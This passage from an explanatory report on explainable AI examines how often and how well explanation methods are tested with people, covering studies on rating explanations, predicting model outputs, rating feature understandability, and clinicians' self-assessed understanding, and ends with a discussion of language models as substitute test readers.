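| Areas of this scan that didn't matter | 5 |
| Areas of this scan that did matter | 6 |
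| Similar scans and their predictions | 6 |

The network was the same in every row, but its rating ranged from 2 to 6 depending on the picture beside the prediction. This is a strong argument against assigning each algorithm a fixed place on an explainability axis, as the DARPA chart does. The ratings don't establish that the students understood the network any better. The students never had to use the explanations, and Herm and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perception, not understanding.

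### Predicting what a model will do

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) reports two studies that used tests as well as ratings, each with 168 participants. In one, people who worked in schools looked at models that predict which students will fail. In the other, people who worked in property rental looked at models that predict which houses will sell for at least $645,000.

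Each participant saw one interpretable model, either a decision tree or a linear regression, and one black box, a random forest with or without SHAP explanations. For each model, they had to predict its output for a student or house and name its most important feature overall. They also rated how well they understood the model and how confusing it was.

The table gives the results for the school data. Precision here is the share of true positives among the 25% of students with the highest scores, because the imagined school could tutor only a quarter of its students.

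| Model | Accuracy | Precision in the top 25% | People who named the right feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 82% | 58% | 78% |
| Linear regression | 87% | 70% | 94% |
| Random forest | 87% | 70% | 87% |
| Random forest with SHAP | 87% | 70% | 96% |

The linear regression was as accurate as the forest, and people named its most important feature about as often as they did for the forest with SHAP. The school could choose either without giving up accuracy or, on this test, comprehensibility. The decision tree did worst on all three measures.

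People also had trouble with the tree for the houses. The 76 people who saw it gave three main answers, chosen by 30, 24 and 20 of them, so at most 39% can have been right. Many picked the feature at the top of the diagram or one at the bottom. A feature that appears in several lower questions can matter more overall than the one at the top, but picking the top is a natural mistake because every house passes through that question. Of the people who saw the linear regression, 85% chose the same answer, the house's grade.

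Bell and colleagues conclude that black-box models may be as explainable as interpretable ones. In both studies, people predicted the output of both kinds about equally well, with no significant difference. But the black-box result averages the forest with SHAP and the forest without it, which sometimes differed greatly. With the housing data, people predicted the forest's output best when they had SHAP. Without it, they did significantly worse than people who saw the tree. With the student data, they did best without SHAP, though that advantage wasn't significant.

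The black box was also only partly opaque, because everyone saw how important each feature was to the model overall, even in the version without SHAP. On the sample screen for that version, darker shading marked the more important features, so people could rely partly on the shading to name the top one. Each person also answered only one question of each kind per model, about one of four students or houses. Four cases are too few to show how well people can predict a model in general.

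Bell and colleagues add that a black box may be both the most accurate and the most explainable choice. Their best evidence on accuracy comes from the housing data, where XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting, had a precision of 85%, against 78% for the tree. But the participants saw the forest, not XGBoost, and the forest had the same precision as the tree.

People rated the interpretable models significantly more confusing in both studies. In the school study, those who called a model confusing were generally worse at predicting its output, except when they saw the forest without SHAP. Bell and colleagues suspect that extra material such as a tree diagram or a formula overloads some readers. That is plausible, but the groups who called a model confusing were small (14 people for the forest without SHAP), and people may also call a model confusing because they sense that their predictions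 are wrong.

### Rating the features

An explanation can also fail because the reader doesn't know one of the features. "Your ALT is below average" means nothing to someone who has never heard of ALT, a liver enzyme. The Feature Understandability Scale measures how well people understand each feature with eight or nine questions, answered on a five-point scale. The questions cover whether people understand the feature, how it is measured, and how it relates to the outcome.

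*Improving Explanations* used the scale to choose a model's features. The researchers collected ratings for two datasets, one about phone customers who might leave and one about medical signs of smoking. They removed incomplete and very fast responses, keeping 54 of 163, which left about 13.5 ratings per feature. They then picked the ten most predictive features in each dataset and kept the five with the best ratings.

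The average rating of the chosen features improved by 0.30 to 0.36 points on a scale from 1 (most understandable) to 5 (least understandable). The researchers note that this is about a quarter of the gap between the best-rated and worst-rated features. The change is still small for a five-point scale, and people's ratings of the same feature varied a lot.

Surprisingly, the worst-rated features were everyday terms, "hearing (left)" in the medical data and "Partner" in the phone data. The researchers suspect that people didn't know what values these features could take. If so, the bank might improve its explanations more by writing "hearing in the left ear: normal" than by dropping the feature.

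Familiar features don't guarantee a clear explanation either. One of the new explanations gives "their streaming movies category is No internet service" as a reason why a customer will stay. A reader may know every word and still not see what this has to do with staying. The raters were also friends and contacts of the researchers and of one another, rather than the people the explanations were for. Nobody has yet tested whether the new explanations are easier to understand.

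### Clinicians' views of their own understanding

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of models that read medical images. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured understanding, 25 reported a positive effect, six had mixed results and two reported a negative effect.

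Most of this apparent evidence that explanations help clinicians understand models consists of ratings. Twenty of the 51 studies were descriptive, with no comparison group, so a "positive effect" in one of them may mean only that clinicians gave an explanation a high score. Counting studies by the direction of their effect also gives a survey of three doctors the same weight as an experiment with 40.

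Most of the studies were small, with a median of ten evaluators, and Ud Din and colleagues judged only eight to have a low risk of bias. The largest study, with 118 participants, was about explanations for people without medical expertise, so it isn't evidence about clinicians.

In one of the eight better studies, Wysocki and colleagues showed 27 ophthalmologists six kinds of model output and compared the doctors' actual understanding with their self-assessments. The doctors understood some kinds better than others, and they often overestimated their understanding. Ud Din and colleagues conclude that ratings "systematically overestimate" comprehension. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which physicians paid no more attention to explanations when the model's advice was unsafe. That study measured attention, so the claim about comprehension is based mainly on 27 people in one specialty.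 This evidence is still a good reason to doubt the 25 positive results, because few of the studies checked the ratings against a test.

More detail doesn't necessarily help users understand an explanation. In another of the better studies, 28 clinicians saw increasingly detailed explanations of a breast-cancer model and rated the more detailed ones harder to understand.

### How many papers test with people

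*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found that 128 of 18,254 papers about explainable AI, or 0.7%, had tested an explanation method with people. The researchers read only the 253 papers whose title or abstract contained a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback", and set aside 16 of those as off topic.

The true share is probably higher. The search looked for "human", "user" or "end-user" closely followed by a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". It would have missed abstracts that mentioned only a "user study", a common name for this kind of test, because "study" wasn't on the list. It would also have missed abstracts that mentioned only "participants" or "radiologists". The abstract by Herm and colleagues fits the search because it mentions "user experiments".

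Suh and colleagues reply that even if their count were too low by a factor of ten, only 7% of papers would have tested with people. But two reviews they cite suggest the share could be higher than that. In a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, about a fifth evaluated their methods with users. In a review of explainable reinforcement learning by Wells and Bednarz, eight of 25 papers did.

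Reviews of applied work report mixed findings. Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues (2025) report in *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics* that 44% of 43 biomedical papers proposed some human-centered validation. *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* (2024) reports that most of the 512 journal articles it covers relied on anecdotal evidence or expert opinion.

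| Papers counted | Number | Share tested with people |
|---|---|---|
| All papers with explainability terms | 18,254 | 0.7% |
| Those that also mentioned evaluation by people | 237 | 54% |
| Papers from leading AI conferences | 300 | about 20% |
| Papers on explainable reinforcement learning | 25 | 32% |
| Selected biomedical applications | 43 | 44% (proposed) |

These shares differ mainly because the reviews use different denominators. The 0.7% is a share of all papers that mention explainable AI, including those that use explanations for scientific discovery and have no end user. The 54% is a share of only the papers that mentioned evaluation by people, so it is surprising that nearly half of them hadn't done any. Eshkiki and colleagues began with 1,578 search results and picked the 43 papers they considered most relevant and significant, which may favor careful work. A paper that proposes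 a validation also may not have carried it out.

The reviews also differ in what they count as a test with people. If a researcher shows a heat map to one radiologist, who says it looks right, one review might count this as a test and another as anecdotal evidence. None of these figures is a good estimate for the whole field, but papers that test with people are a minority in every broad sample.

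Many of the existing tests are weak. Of the 128 papers Suh and colleagues counted, 13 didn't report how many people took part. Some tested only two or three experts, and many used college students instead of the pilots or doctors the method was for. Many asked little more than whether people found the method explainable, or compared its explanations with obviously worse ones, such as explanations with grammatical errors. Very few people would prefer the ones with errors, so the bank would learn little from that comparison.

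### Why tests are rare

Cost explains the lack of user studies less well than one might expect. Bell and colleagues paid the 168 participants in their school study roughly $700 in total, before the recruiting platform's fees. Participants took about nine minutes and earned an average of $28.73 an hour. Many research groups could afford that. Specialists are harder to recruit. The three fraud analysts in the experiments described earlier were all that their company employed. A shortage of specialists can explain the small samples in medicine, but not the papers on loans or school grades that test no users.

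The lack of an agreed measure makes it hard to combine results. Ud Din and colleagues couldn't do a meta-analysis of the medical imaging studies because the studies' tasks and outcomes differed too much. But a researcher can still run a single test without an agreed measure, for example by asking people to predict a model's output.

Differences between readers probably matter more. Ud Din and colleagues reviewed one study in which radiologists gave poor ratings to attribution maps of prostate scans, and another in which radiologists responded well to explanations based on clinical concepts. A test with radiologists is also weak evidence about how fraud analysts would respond. The developers of a general method such as SHAP would need a separate test for each group of users and each task, and they may have no particular user in mind, so it makes sense for them to leave the testing to whoever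 applies the method. But the people who apply it often assume that it has already been tested.

Some researchers think they don't need to test whether people understand their explanations. Among the 109 papers that mentioned evaluation by people but hadn't done any, Suh and colleagues found some that called their method explainable by design. Others had trained it on data from people or compared its output with people's labels. Comparing output with labels measures plausibility, not what a reader would conclude from the explanation. Many people misread the decision trees in the study by Bell and colleagues, even though the trees were explainable by design.

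Journals and conferences allow this to continue by not requiring tests. Otherwise, few of those 109 papers could have appeared in them, although about a quarter of the whole collection consists of preprints, which don't need a reviewer's approval. Knowing about the problem doesn't seem to be enough to make researchers test. Eleven of the 253 papers cited a well-known 2017 article by Miller and colleagues that criticized the lack of testing, but only six of those 11 had tested with people, about the same rate as the rest. Eleven papers are too few to prove much, though. Doctors who could object to a bad explanation may also never see the research, because only 12 of the 51 medical imaging studies appeared in journals meant mainly for practicing clinicians.

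Researchers often blame the shortage of user studies on automatic scores, such as infidelity, which they can calculate overnight without recruiting participants. This may be true of papers that introduce new methods, since Suh and colleagues found that those without user tests nearly always reported algorithmic performance. It fits applied work less well. The 512 articles reviewed in *Recent Applications of Explainable AI (XAI)* mostly rely on examples and opinions instead of automatic scores, and the easiest substitute for a user test is a picture of an explanation that looks sensible.

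Suh and colleagues also answer the objection that people are biased and that a representative sample is hard to find. They point out that the same is true of the datasets used to measure accuracy, which people also collected and labeled, yet researchers still measure accuracy. They are right that an imperfect test is better than none, but the comparison isn't exact, because thousands of researchers can reuse a dataset, while each new explanation method needs a new test with people.

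### Language models as substitute readers

Using a language model in place of human readers could make these tests much cheaper. Researchers already use models to rate explanations, as in the clarity scores for Qwen3's reasoning described earlier. But these ratings are a substitute for people's ratings, which are themselves a doubtful measure of what people understand.

Giving the language model the same test as the analysts, such as predicting whether the bank's model will hold a payment, would be more useful. But the language model could pass a test that the analysts would fail, because it can keep track of forty log-odds contributions at once, which most people can't. It may also have learned enough about fraud to predict the decision without using the explanation.

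The bank could check for this by giving 50 explanations to both the analysts and the language model. If the explanations that mislead the analysts also mislead the language model, the bank could use the language model to screen new designs and have the analysts test only the best few. If not, the language model's score would measure only its own ability.

### Preferring an explanation without understanding it

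People may want explanations that they can't use. Bell and colleagues cite a study of a system used in employment services, in which users preferred explanations that made no sense to them over no explanation at all. This preference can be sensible, because an employee may need something to write in a file or tell a client, and an explanation may serve that purpose even if nobody understands it.

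Preferences among explanation methods have the same limitation. In the review by Ud Din and colleagues, clinicians compared methods in 18 studies and showed a clear preference in 14. In one of the studies, ten clinicians preferred SHAP in 58% of cases. They also accepted the model's prediction 86% of the time, even on cases that it had misclassified, so what they liked about the explanations didn't help them notice the mistakes.

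The same caution applies to asking people how much accuracy they would give up for an explanation. The ratings Herm and colleagues collected can't show this, because the students never saw the models' accuracy. Suppose the bank asks its analysts, and they say they would miss two more frauds in every hundred in exchange for a decision tree they can read. At €500 per missed fraud, that would cost €1,000 for every hundred frauds. Their answer is a legitimate statement of what they value, but it assumes they can read the tree, and many of the people who saw the housing tree could not read it. The bank should test the analysts on the tree first and then ask them again.
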